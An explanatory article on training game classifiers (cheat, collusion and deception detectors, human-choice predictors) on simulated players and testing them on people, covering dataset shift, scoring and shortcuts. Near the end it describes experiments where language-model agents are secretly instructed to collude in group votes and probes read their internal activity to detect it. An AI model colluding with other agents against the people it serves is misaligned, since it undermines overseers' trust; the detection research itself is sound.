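# Training classifiers on simulated players and testing them on people: distribution shift and how far results transfer

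## What does it mean to train on simulated players and test on people?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes. For games, researchers build classifiers to detect cheating, for example, or to predict whether a customer will accept an offer. Training a classifier requires many examples labeled with the right answer, and these are hard to get for human players. Many researchers therefore have simulated players, meaning artificial players of any kind, play the game thousands of times, and they train the classifier on the records. But they usually want to use the classifier on human players, and a good score on simulated matches doesn't show whether it will work on them.

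### A match record and its label

Blackjack is a simple enough example to show in full. The player tries to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over, and sees only one of the dealer's first two cards. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for ESP Cheater Simulation* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) includes a hand in which the dealer shows a ten and hides a three. The player holds a five and a three, draws a six and stops at 14. The next card in the deck is an eight. The dealer must draw until reaching at least 17, so takes the eight and wins with 21.

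The cards and the player's actions are the input, x, and each measured property of the input is a feature. The label, y, is the answer the classifier should give: an honest player, or a cheater who could see the hidden cards. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, describe a classifier as a function h that takes the features and returns a class. Training means searching among many candidate functions for the one with the lowest average loss on n labelled examples,

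(1/n) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where the loss ℓ is a penalty for disagreement between prediction and label. Many classifiers first compute a probability and then turn it into a class by means of a threshold.

A good classifier would treat this hand as weak evidence that the player is honest. With all the cards face up, the player loses whatever happens. Drawing again makes 22, stopping at eight lets the dealer reach 19, and doubling the bet doubles the loss. A cheater who cared only about money would have surrendered at once and lost half the bet. This player didn't surrender, but a cheater who wanted to look honest might also have taken the full loss on purpose.

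Park and colleagues recorded 10,000 playthroughs by each type of player to train the classifier, another 2,000 to choose among versions of it, and 2,000 more to test it. The classifier learns nothing from the test matches, so its score on them estimates how well it will do on new matches by the same players. Kouw and Loog explain that the usual guarantees assume new cases come from the same distribution as the training data. When they don't, it helps to distinguish source data, on which the classifier trains (here simulated matches), from target data, on which its users want to apply it (here human matches).

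### Where simulated players get their behaviour

A scripted player follows rules that somebody wrote. *Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2023) used scripted players as travel agents who choose one of seven hotel reviews to send to a customer. Each agent is a small decision tree with at most two levels of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the hotel is good or whether the customer accepted last time. The "greedy" agent always sends the best review. The "honest" one sends the best review of a good hotel and the worst review of a bad one. The researchers' building blocks allow 1,179 such trees, and they picked twelve to play against people. Scripts can be far more elaborate, but a scripted player's behaviour varies only as much as its rules allow.

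Reinforcement learning gives the player a goal instead of rules. The programmer defines a reward, the player starts by acting more or less at random, and an algorithm raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the same program. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, used self-play to train a player for an online strategy game, with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and no human games to learn from. They first placed the two bases close together, because a player moving at random would almost never reach a distant one, and then moved them apart in stages. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The procedure does not reward playing like a person, so where the program resembles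 one, the likely reason is that the same moves are good for both.

A language-model player receives text and returns text. In *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) generated 200 games of Werewolf, in which villagers try to identify a hidden team of wolves through discussion. They gave each model the rules and the events its role could observe, then asked for its next legal action, without any advice on strategy. Software must then convert the reply into a move. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) describes a game environment in which a parser turns each free-text answer into a vote, a team proposal, an accusation or another legal action. The player's behaviour comes from the model's training and the prompt. Because these players can hold a conversation, they are the obvious choice for games about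 lying and persuasion.

A simulated player can also be a cognitive model, which is a psychological theory of human decision-making written as a program. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one called the "Intuitive Gamer", which looks only one step ahead. It scores each move by how far the move advances its own goal and blocks the opponent's, then chooses at random, with better moves more likely. When 238 people estimated the expected outcomes of 121 mostly unfamiliar board games, simulated games between these players accounted for 81% of the variance in the average estimates. That is about as much as any model could explain, given how much the participants differed. A version that searched about five steps ahead accounted for only 65%, so the stronger player was a worse model of beginners.

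The remaining kind of simulated player learns by imitating logs of human play. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Maia-3, a model trained on fast chess games from the website Lichess. Given a position and both players' ratings, it correctly predicts the human's move 57.1% of the time, a record for that test. Researchers can set the ratings to simulate a beginner or a master.

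However, source data require a simulator to play whole matches as a person would, which is harder than predicting that person's next move. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) makes this point about Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on human data from 160 experiments. Centaur predicts choices well, but the sequences of choices it generates by itself differ systematically from human ones. To see how this can happen, suppose a program always predicts that a person will repeat their last choice. It will be right on most trials, because people switch rarely. But when it generates choices itself, it may never switch, even after the rewards have reversed.

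### Why researchers use them anyway

The main reason to train on simulated players is that their labels are certain, because the researcher decides which players can see hidden information. Real players are harder to label. Park and colleagues study cheats that reveal hidden information, such as "wallhacks", which show opponents behind walls. These cheats alter no game files, and the resulting play can look like skill or luck. Cheaters also switch them on and off, honest players on a lucky streak get punished, and hardly any cheaters confess.

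Simulation can also produce far more data than human studies. Shapira and colleagues built a mobile app and collected 87,000 decisions from 245 people, which is a lot for behavioural research. The simulator that Straka and colleagues released advances more than 40 million game turns per second on one graphics processor, although they measured that speed with random moves, and a trained player would need extra time to compute each move. Researchers can also simulate rare behaviour as often as they like. If a certain trick appears in one real match in a thousand, they can still make it half of the simulated data.

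Simulated players also avoid some privacy problems. *Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024) lists privacy and legal requirements among the obstacles to collecting human choices, along with cost, delay and inattentive participants. Yang and colleagues didn't need to anonymise their game dialogue, because no person had written any of it. Deleting the names from human logs may not be enough to anonymise them. Monroe and colleagues cite earlier work that reliably identified individual chess players from just a few of their games.

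### A cheating simulator without people

Park and colleagues' framework uses most of these advantages. It trains an honest player and a cheater by reinforcement learning, and the cheater can see more of the game. In Gridworld, a player walks around an 11-by-11 board, collecting items and avoiding lava, and earns more for an item the sooner it gets there. The honest player sees only a three-by-three patch in front of it, while the cheater sees the whole board. In Blackjack, the cheater sees the dealer's hidden card and the order of the deck.

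The extra information helps the cheater: when it makes no attempt to hide, it wins about 0.70 of its original bet per hand of Blackjack, while the honest player loses 0.03, and it finishes a Gridworld episode in about 46 steps instead of 62. The detector is a classifier that reads the record of a whole episode. Given one cheating and one honest episode of Gridworld, it rates the cheating one as more suspicious about 80% of the time. The cheater and detector then train against each other, with the cheater losing reward for looking suspicious and the detector learning from the cheater's newest behaviour. When the penalty for looking suspicious is large enough, the detector performs close to chance, and the cheater still earns more than the honest player.

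These experiments use no human play. The same kinds of agent produced both the training and the test matches. Park and colleagues concede that their assumptions are strong, and they leave checking how similar their players are to real ones for future work. Each simulated player plays almost as well as it can given what it sees, and the cheater can read the exact probability that the detector assigns to it. Real cheaters vary in skill and find out at most whether the system caught them.

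The study still establishes several things about simulated players. Access to hidden information leaves traces in a player's route even when every move is legal. A detector that uses the whole record does better than one that uses only an episode's length or total reward, and a detector that stops learning gets worse at catching a cheater that keeps learning. A failure would also have been informative, because a detector that can't separate two agents this different would be unlikely to work on people.

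We can't tell from the study how often the detector would accuse an honest person. All its honest examples come from agents trained towards one goal, and more matches by the same agents would not show how honest people vary. The labels record with certainty which agent was playing, so a cheater that behaved honestly for a whole episode still counts as a cheater. A game company may or may not want to punish such a player.

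Labels can also be certain with human players, though on a smaller scale. *Shoot the Honey, Cloak the Player* (2026) tested a detector for aimbots, programs that aim for the player, on twenty paid participants. Each played two matches of Counter-Strike 2, one of them with an aimbot, and the detector classified all 40 matches correctly. Its estimated false-alarm rate was 3.49 × 10⁻⁸ per player, against 1.84 × 10⁻⁵ in simulation, so the simulated rate was about 500 times too high. But twenty honest matches are far too few to count errors that rare, and the estimate depends on a rule for combining the players' encounters with decoys. People asked to cheat may also behave differently from people who cheat to win.

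### Three study designs

Park and colleagues draw both their training set and their test set from simulated players. A "held-out" score from such a study covers only new matches by the same players, though readers can easily mistake it for evidence about new players.

In a simulated-to-human study, researchers train a classifier on simulated matches and test it on human ones. In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a deception detector for the hidden-role game Avalon on generated games, then tested it on 25 held-out generated games and 20 human games. Shapira and colleagues (2024) trained a predictor of human choices on data from language-model players and tested it on people. The transfer gap is the score on held-out simulated matches minus the score on human matches.

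A mixed-to-human study adds some human data to the training set. An early example, *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019), used gambles instead of matches. It generated about 100,000 choices between gambles, used a cognitive model to predict how often people would pick each option, and trained a neural network on those predictions. It then fine-tuned the network on a human data set of only 90 problems. The persuasion-game study of 2023 mixed its human decisions with those of simulated customers, who follow a few rules of thumb and improve with practice.

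Mixed designs need another comparison, because the human part of the training data may account for all of the classifier's success on people. Researchers can check this by training the same classifier on human data alone and scoring it on the same human matches. That score, the human-trained reference, means little unless they state how much human data they used, because a reference trained on 90 examples is much easier to beat than one trained on 90,000.

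### Dataset shift

A transfer gap arises when simulated and human matches differ in ways that matter to the classifier. The general term is dataset shift: any difference between source and target data in the joint distribution P(x, y), the probability of seeing input x together with label y. One can split this distribution in two ways,

P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y),

and each simple form of shift changes one factor while its partner stays fixed.

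| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x), how often each behaviour occurs | P(y\|x), what the behaviour implies about the label | |
| Label shift | P(y), how common each class is | P(x\|y), how each class behaves | prior shift |
| Conditional shift | P(y\|x), what a behaviour implies about the label | P(x), in the strict textbook case | concept shift, concept drift |

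Blackjack can illustrate covariate, label and conditional shift. Covariate shift occurs if people often draw another card at eighteen, which a well-trained agent would seldom do, but such a hand is just as strong a sign of cheating as it was in the simulation. Label shift occurs if human cheaters and honest people play just like their simulated counterparts, but one person in a hundred cheats, whereas half of the simulated hands came from a cheater. This also changes P(y|x), by Bayes' rule, but the new class proportions fully account for the change. Under conditional shift, they don't. For example, surrendering early might be a sign of a cheater who knows the hand is lost in the simulation, but a sign of a nervous beginner among people. A classifier trained on the simulation would then accuse the beginner of cheating.

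*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of programs that track what students know, calls this last form perhaps the hardest to adapt to, because P(y|x) is what a classifier tries to estimate. Kouw and Loog say that adapting to it is impossible without labelled target data. For the other two forms, partial information about the target, such as unlabelled matches or the new class proportions, can be enough. Real cases may combine several forms, and then learning often fails unless the two kinds of data are related in a way the classifier can exploit.

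### Scores

How large a gap looks depends on which score is used. In a set of 1,000 human matches, 50 of which involve cheating, a detector might flag 80 matches and be right about 40 of them.

- Accuracy is the share of all matches that the detector classifies correctly, here 95%. A detector that never flagged anyone would also reach 95%, so accuracy says little when one class is rare.
- Precision is the share of flagged matches that really involve cheating, here 40 out of 80, or 50%.
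- Recall is the share of cheating matches that the detector flags, here 40 out of 50, or 80%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), here about 0.62. It is low whenever either of them is low.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the detector gives a random cheating match a higher score than a random honest one. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. It needs no threshold and doesn't depend on how common cheating is.
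- Expected calibration error measures how far predicted probabilities lie from observed frequencies. One groups the matches by predicted probability, takes the difference between the average prediction and the actual share of cheating in each group, and averages the sizes of these differences, weighting by group size.

A detector's calibration can get much worse without changing its AUROC. If a well-calibrated detector halved all its probabilities, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but 80% of the matches it rated 40% likely to involve cheating would actually involve cheating.

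## How do simulated players behave differently from people?

Simulated players can differ from people in what they optimise, how skilled they are, what mistakes they make, what they remember and learn during a match, which conventions they share with other players, how they write, and how much they vary between players. Researchers have measured all of these differences, but mostly in different games and on different scales, so nobody can yet say which matters most. They are only possible causes of a transfer gap, because the studies compared behaviour and didn't measure such a gap.

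### What the player optimises

Chess programs have long been compared with people, because Lichess stores every move of the more than a billion games people have played there. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) counted how often chess programs chose the move a person had made in the same position. It used nine groups of players, rated from 1100 to 1900 (the Lichess average was 1525), and roughly 500,000 positions per group.

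Stockfish, a program that searches many moves ahead for the best one, matched 33–41% of the human moves. Leela, which learned chess by playing against itself, matched at most 46%. The Maia programs use Leela's kind of neural network but were trained to predict human moves, each on 12 million human games from one rating group. They matched up to 53% of moves. Their lowest result was 46%, when the program trained on 1900-rated players predicted the moves of 1100-rated players.

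Search partly explains why chess programs play differently from people. Looking ahead makes the programs strong, but when Maia did it, its accuracy at predicting human moves fell by 5–10 percentage points. People at different levels also turned out to have a lot in common. The Maia programs for 1100-rated and 1900-rated players chose the same move in 65% of positions, and no Maia program agreed that often with Stockfish or Leela.

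Later programs have come closer to human play. In a test on 884,049 positions, Monroe and colleagues report that Maia matched 51.6% of human moves, its successor Maia-2 matched 52.0%, Allie matched 55.9%, and Maia-3 matched a record 57.1%. No program could match every move, since two people with the same rating often play different moves in the same position. Allie, the subject of *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), also imitates how long people think and when they resign, which earlier chess engines didn't attempt.

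### Skill and mistakes

A common way to make a weaker simulated player is to limit how far a strong one can search. In chess, the result doesn't play like a weak human. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested 15 versions of Stockfish with different search limits, and every version matched strong players' moves more often than weak players' moves. The strongest version was the best predictor of even fairly weak players' moves. One version of Leela matched 40% of moves whether the people were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. An engine can therefore win about as often as people at a given level while making quite different mistakes.

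Maia predicted human moves better than Leela did, even when those moves were blunders, because its training data includes human mistakes. The researchers defined a blunder as a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least ten percentage points.

But the same mistake can have different causes. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied Maia-2, a single network that takes the player's rating as an input. The researchers collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at a low rating setting but finds the best move at a high one. They trained simple classifiers to read 172 facts about the position, such as threats to particular pieces, from the network's internal activity. These classifiers were about 96% accurate at every rating setting, so the network still had the information when it played like a beginner. The researchers then retrained only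 the last layer, which turns the internal activity into a move. In the lowest rating band, the share of best moves on new positions rose from 14.4% to 82.8%.

A human beginner who loses a piece may not have seen the threat at all. This difference doesn't matter while the simulated and human beginners make the same moves. But the simulated beginner's extra knowledge could affect its play in unusual situations, even if it matches people well in ordinary games. Jiao and colleagues didn't compare the network with real beginners in this way, and they deliberately chose positions where the rating setting changes the move.

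Inattention is harder to study, partly because researchers remove it from their data. The Maia and Maia-3 teams both discarded moves made with less than 30 seconds left on the clock, since people in a hurry play erratically. This makes the test less noisy, but a simulated player trained on the remaining moves learns little about how people play under time pressure.

### Memory and learning during a match

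In repeated rock-paper-scissors, the only way to win consistently is to notice a pattern in the opponent's play. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) used existing records of 411 people who had made 129,087 choices against 15 bots in 300-round games. Four language models then played the same bots, with instructions based on those given to the people. Each model played 20 games against each bot. A win added three points and a loss subtracted one.

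Some of the bots followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing whatever would beat the opponent's previous move. The others looked for patterns in the opponent's choices and countered the move they predicted. A player who worked out what either kind was doing could beat it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did. Against the fixed-rule bots, these models approached the best possible win rate sooner, although people eventually reached a similar level. People averaged close to chance against the three most complex of these bots, while the three models did so only against the hardest one. Against the two toughest pattern-seeking bots, people won less often than they would have by playing randomly, but the three models didn't. Unlike people and the other models, the fourth model, GPT OSS 120B, won less often as the game went on. The researchers suspect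 that it couldn't make use of a long history.

To look for possible explanations of the results, the researchers used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model writes and revises programs to improve a score. Here the score measured how well a program predicted a player's next move, and the researchers picked the simplest program that did about as well as the best. The program for people counts how often the opponent has played rock, paper and scissors. The Gemini programs keep separate counts for what the opponent does after each of its own moves, and the GPT-5.1 program has an even larger table.

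Suppose a bot repeats the sequence rock, paper, scissors. Simple counts of its moves don't help predict the next one, because all three are equally common. Separate counts of what follows each move soon show that paper always follows rock. The program for people can still learn to beat this bot, because it also tracks which replies have worked after each combination of moves, but that takes longer.

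These programs are hypotheses about the players, and the human one describes an average person. But the programs differ in more than their parameter values. Even with its parameters refitted to the language models' games, the human program predicted those games worse than the models' own programs did. Likewise, the models' programs, refitted to human games, predicted them worse than the human program did. The programs for the three stronger models were almost interchangeable.

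Memory also matters in chess because people form plans and follow them. A perfect player would have little use for it, since the best move depends almost entirely on the current position. Giving Maia the previous six moves by each side raised its accuracy at predicting human moves by about three percentage points. Monroe and colleagues found a substantial gain from adding seven earlier positions but no further gain from adding 31. *Otter* (2026) describes a model that uses both the game's history and time, and that matched 54.7–57.1% of moves, depending on the players' level. A version given only the position matched 47.6%.

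### Conventions, and equal results by different routes

A convention is a habit that works because other players share it. Two copies of a program trained by self-play might start using an otherwise pointless move as a signal, and no person would understand it. The copies might also never discover the conventions that people use. Trading is a better test of this than chess, because chess players have nothing to gain from cooperating.

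*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares people, language models and "Bayesian" agents in the same trading games. The 216 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, each starting with ten chips of each colour. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everybody, while each player had a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for each of the other colours. Players took turns to propose a trade, nine turns in all, and were paid for what they gained in one of their two games. Groups of language models and groups of Bayesian agents then played the same games. The Bayesian agents are programs written for this game that estimate the other players' values from their decisions and propose the trade with the highest expected gain.

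In the version with three colours, human groups achieved 59% of the highest total gain possible without making anyone worse off, and groups of GPT-4o players achieved 62%. By that score alone, GPT-4o would look like a good substitute for people.

Their trades were very different, though. People usually proposed trades that would benefit themselves, and they asked for about as many chips as they offered. The language models often offered many chips for a few, sometimes up to five for one. Other models usually accepted these proposals, which earned the proposer little or even lost it money. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they gave and were often rejected, but they still earned the most, 74–80% of the maximum across the versions of the game.

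The total gain doesn't show these differences because it doesn't depend on the price. Suppose a green chip is worth $0.50 to both players, while a blue chip is worth $0.20 to the seller and $0.90 to the buyer. If the buyer pays one green chip for a blue chip, the seller gains $0.30 and the buyer gains $0.40, for a total of $0.70. If the buyer pays two green chips, the seller gains $0.80 and the buyer loses $0.10, which is again a total of $0.70. A classifier given the individual offers could easily tell these trades apart.

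GPT-4o players often gave away chips early that they could have traded for more later, while people more often passed up good deals. In one game, a person turned down two green chips for three blue ones, which would have brought a ten-cent profit, and never made up for it. The player may have been inattentive or thought the offer unfair. By design, the Bayesian agents never refuse a profitable trade.

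Trading one chip for one is a plausible human convention because it's easy to work out and looks fair. Generous offers worked for the language models because their partners were copies of themselves that accepted readily. These models hadn't learned the game by self-play, but the problem is similar, since each group contained only one kind of player. Qian and colleagues therefore couldn't observe how people would play with such generous partners.

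People adapt to the kind of opponent they face. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviews an experiment with a guessing game in which players try to come closest to a certain fraction of the average guess. People chose lower numbers when they played against language models than when they played against other people. So the moves people make against simulated opponents may not represent how they play against each other.

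### Style of language

The largest recorded differences between people and language models are in how they write. Some of the clearest numbers come from conversations with AI assistants, which are only indirect evidence about games. For *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) collected 2,124 conversations in which 146 people asked an assistant for help with travel plans, recipes, gifts or learning a skill. They compared these with 1,856 conversations in which a language model played the user, following one of 85 personal profiles.

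| | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Turns per conversation | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Tokens (words or parts of words) per user turn | 37 | 178 |
| Conversations with a polite user | 4.7% | 99.8% |
| Only positive feedback to the assistant | 25% | 99.6% |
| No feedback at all | 72% | 0.3% |
| User promises to follow the advice | 14% | 96% |
| Assistant's help rated highly useful | 98.5% | 99.5% |

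The simulated users wrote nearly five times as much per turn as people did, thanked the assistant and promised to do as it suggested. People mostly just typed a short request. When planning gifts, 55% of the simulated users looked at a range of options without asking for details about any of them, compared with 6% of people. Yet the assistant's help was about equally useful to both groups.

The comparison is imperfect because people talked to assistants from several companies, while the simulated users talked only to OpenAI's models. Also, another language model judged the tone and feedback, although it agreed with manual checks at least 89% of the time. Neither problem could plausibly explain a gap between 5% and 99.8%, but different instructions to the simulated users might well reduce it.

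*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) compares how often people and language models use eight negotiation tactics per sentence. In Diplomacy, seven players fight over a map of Europe and negotiate in private before each move, and their promises are not binding. The researchers sampled 1,000 negotiation phases from games between people and had three language models write a reply to the other player's last message. A fourth model checked each message for the eight tactics: discussing moves, sharing information about other players, reasoning, building rapport, apologising, giving personal thoughts, complimenting and reassuring.

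Magistral, a 24-billion-parameter model, came closest to people. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was furthest from them, and differed most in discussing moves and sharing information. All three models had trouble with personal thoughts and reassurance. In the examples Li and colleagues print, people joke, tease, return to earlier agreements and leave themselves room to back out, whereas the models mostly make firm proposals.

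Li and colleagues suggest that training focused on mathematics and code may make a model worse at negotiating like a person. That may be right, but Magistral is also a reasoning model and is three times as large, so the comparison can't separate the effects of size and training.

The researchers fine-tuned all three models on 18,420 human messages from phases in which the player went on to gain territory. This moved the models closer to people, especially in rapport, compliments and apologies, but the gaps in personal thoughts and reassurance remained. The judge is a weak point, since it agreed only moderately with three experts on a test set of 128 messages. The models also wrote single replies and never had to keep up a negotiation, and the selection of human games favoured experienced players.

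### Variety across players

A simulated player can match people's average behavior without resembling any individual person. Suppose 60 out of 100 people always accept a certain kind of offer and the other 40 always refuse it. A simulated player that accepts 60% of the time will reproduce the overall rate, but over repeated offers it will accept some and refuse others, which none of these people do.

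Chess players with the same rating play differently from one another. According to *Matilda* (2026), earlier researchers raised Maia's accuracy at predicting one person's moves by 4–5 percentage points by fine-tuning it on that person's games. This took at least 5,000 games per person and didn't work with about 1,000. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) describes a method that starts from a set of prototype players and needs only about 20 games from a new player.

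The gain isn't always that large. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026), fine-tuning Maia-2 on individual players improved its average accuracy by only 0.5%. The researchers argue that move accuracy is a poor measure of style, rather than concluding that the players had none. This makes sense, because many positions have an obvious move that almost everybody plays.

Language-model players may vary too little. Teo cites a market experiment in which their behaviour was less diverse than people's. Researchers can add variety by giving each player a different personality, but then the result depends heavily on the prompt. In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (Jeon, Suh and colleagues, 2025), language models haggled over the price of an item in 1,737 rounds. Sellers with no assigned personality got the better of the deal 33% of the time. Sellers told to be altruistic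 did so 15% of the time, and those told to be competitive 65%. The choice of model mattered even more, with rates from 5% to 68%. The study had no human players, so its results don't show whether real sellers vary as much, or how many of them are altruistic.

### Do stronger models behave more like people?

Stronger simulated players behave more like people, up to a point. An early version of Leela that still moved almost at random matched at most 26% of human moves, while the strongest version matched 46%. Good moves are often obvious to people too, so a very weak program plays more like them as it improves. Language models show a similar pattern. In an earlier study of ten-round rock-paper-scissors, GPT-3.5 did no better than chance and GPT-4 was still worse than people. The three stronger models in the 2026 study improved during a game, as people do, whereas the weaker GPT OSS got worse.

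Beyond human level, though, more skill can make a simulated player less like people. In rock-paper-scissors, the strongest models spotted patterns that people missed. Collins and colleagues' stronger board-game player modeled beginners less accurately than their weaker one. In an experiment on dividing a sum of money, described in Teo's review, models with better reasoning came closer to the theoretical solution than to what people did. In another set of bargaining and cooperation games, GPT-3.5 behaved much like people, but GPT-4 was more rational than they were.

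Teo covers 15 studies from 2022 to 2026 and finds that language models are mostly fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people. (In an equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only their own choice.) Teo treats these differences as pointing the same way, but being more cooperative can mean being further from equilibrium. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so the equilibrium is for both to betray. In one of the studies, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people only 37%, which put the model further from equilibrium.

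This is also a problem for Teo's proposed explanation, which is that language models reproduce the textbook solution of a well-known game, while people deviate from it systematically because they can't do the full calculation. That explanation fits the guessing game, where the models' choices were closer to equilibrium than people's, but not a model that cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma, whose textbook solution is as well known as any.

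The review also includes exceptions. Language models did worse than people in games that require coordination, and in a comparison with data from 88,595 people, the models' average behaviour was statistically indistinguishable from that of a random person. Teo also warns that the sizes of the differences are hard to compare, because the studies measured different outcomes and many took their human results from older experiments instead of testing people under the same conditions. Teo worked largely from abstracts, which often omit sample sizes, and could extract only one pair of cooperation rates, those for the prisoner's dilemma, so there isn't enough data to calculate an average difference.

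The same network design improved both Leela and Maia, so Monroe and colleagues argue that strength and resemblance to people needn't conflict. Leela's network learned from self-play games and helped it beat Stockfish in several tournaments, while Maia-3 is a separate network that learned from human games. Their result shows that a better design helps with either goal, not that a stronger player will play more like a person.

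Whether a more capable model plays more like people therefore depends on whether the goal is to predict people or to win. More capable models are usually better at predicting people. As Maia-3 grew from 5 million to 79 million parameters, its accuracy at predicting people's moves rose from 55.4% to 57.1%. When the goal is to win, extra ability makes a player more like people only until it reaches their level. The language models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones are stronger, so without human data or instructions to imitate people, they may well play less like people in games like rock-paper-scissors.

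## Why do those differences make a classifier fail?

A difference between simulated players and people harms a classifier only if it changes how often the classifier's rule is right. An invented detector with a single rule can show this.

### A collusion detector

Players collude when they secretly help each other at everyone else's expense. Suppose a detector flags anyone who spares an opponent they could have attacked. Half of the simulated players collude. The colluders spare an opponent 80% of the time and the honest agents 5% of the time, so the detector correctly classifies 80% of the colluders and 95% of the honest agents, an accuracy of 87.5%. Out of 10,000 players, it flags 4,000 colluders and 250 honest agents, so its precision is 94%.

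Among people, collusion may be much rarer, say 2% of players. People may also behave differently. Honest people might spare opponents 30% of the time because they are kind, distracted or returning a favour, while human colluders might be more careful and spare them only 60% of the time. The table gives the results for each change alone and for both together.

| Players (10,000 in each case) | Colluders flagged | Honest players flagged | Precision | Accuracy |
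|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, half collude | 4,000 of 5,000 | 250 of 5,000 | 94% | 87.5% |
| Same behaviour, 2% collude | 160 of 200 | 490 of 9,800 | 25% | 94.7% |
| Human behaviour, half collude | 3,000 of 5,000 | 1,500 of 5,000 | 67% | 65% |
| Human behaviour, 2% collude | 120 of 200 | 2,940 of 9,800 | 4% | 69.8% |

If collusion merely becomes rarer, which is label shift, precision falls sharply but accuracy rises, because nearly everyone is now honest and the detector correctly classifies 95% of honest players. Anyone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the detector worked better on people. If behaviour changes too, sparing an opponent becomes weaker evidence of collusion, by more than the change in class proportions can explain. This conditional shift causes all of the loss in accuracy.

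The damage to precision is easiest to separate in terms of odds:

odds that a flagged player colludes = (colluders ÷ honest players) × (colluders' sparing rate ÷ honest players' sparing rate).

In the simulation, the odds are 1 × 16, or 16 to 1. The rarity of collusion divides the odds by 49. The change in behaviour lowers the ratio of sparing rates from 16 to 2, which divides the odds by another 8. Label shift therefore lowers precision more than the change in behaviour does, but it's also easier to correct, since only labelled human matches would show that the ratio had fallen to 2.

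Covariate shift causes errors differently, through inputs that were rare in training. This detector has only two possible inputs, and both are common in the simulation. But a real detector's input may be a whole match, and people get into situations that trained agents rarely reach. Even if every situation still implies the same label, the classifier has had few examples of these situations to learn from and may guess wrong.

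### Shortcuts

Training favours any feature that predicts the label in the source data, whether or not it is related to the behaviour researchers care about. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label only because of how the data was produced or collected.

Twitter bot detection is an indirect example, since it involves no simulated players. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, examined the data sets that researchers use to train bot detectors. On one popular set, a deep neural network had achieved essentially perfect results, but a classifier using a single yes-or-no question could label about 98% of the accounts correctly. At least two such questions worked. One of them relied on how the collectors had chosen the human accounts, which came from a project on natural disasters and had all tweeted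 the word "earthquake". Detectors trained on one data set did badly on others, and even training on all the data sets but one didn't produce good results on the one left out.

The same check would be useful for games. If detecting cheaters is supposed to be hard and a very simple rule does it almost perfectly, the rule probably relies on a shortcut.

Designers of generated games can create shortcuts unintentionally. In Avalon, a leader proposes a team for a quest, everyone votes on it, and an evil member can secretly make the quest fail. Saad and colleagues fixed the outcomes of the quests first and then had a program choose teams and votes to fit them. Every proposed team is approved, so the games lack the evidence about players' roles that a rejected team can provide.

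The program's voting rules also reveal some of the evil players. A good player who isn't on the team votes against it 40% or 60% of the time if its members have attracted enough suspicion on earlier quests, and otherwise never. An evil player who isn't on the team votes against it 20% of the time if all its members are good. Nobody is under suspicion in the first round, so under these rules every first-round vote against a team comes from an evil player. A human good player might cast the same vote because they distrust the leader or are annoyed at being left out, and a detector that had learned the program's rule would wrongly accuse them. The quest outcomes are a smaller problem, since the evil pair can be identified from them alone in only 12 of the 250 games.

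The training procedure created another shortcut. The detector's training input included model answers from the two previous rounds, which named the suspected evil players. Copying the latest answer would solve 18 of the 25 held-out games. In real play, the detector receives its own earlier answers instead, so if it has learned to copy, it will repeat its early mistakes.

Writing style can be a shortcut too, because language models write differently from people. If one model writes the messages of both honest and dishonest players, its general style doesn't reveal which is which. But if the honest examples come from people and the dishonest ones from a simulation, a classifier can get every training example right by learning to tell people from programs. It would then label every human cheater honest. Mixed training data can cause a milder version of this problem. If half the simulated players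 cheat and hardly any of the people do, sounding like a language model becomes evidence of cheating.

A classifier trained on language-model players can learn to detect the instruction to misbehave instead of the misbehavior itself. In one set of experiments, groups of agents discuss a decision and vote, and some agents have secret instructions to push for the option that the evidence doesn't support. The detectors use the agents' internal activity instead of their messages. Published detectors had seemed almost perfect, but in those tests every colluder had been told to collude and no honest agent had. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, added agents who received the same instruction and a sentence saying they had decided not to follow it.

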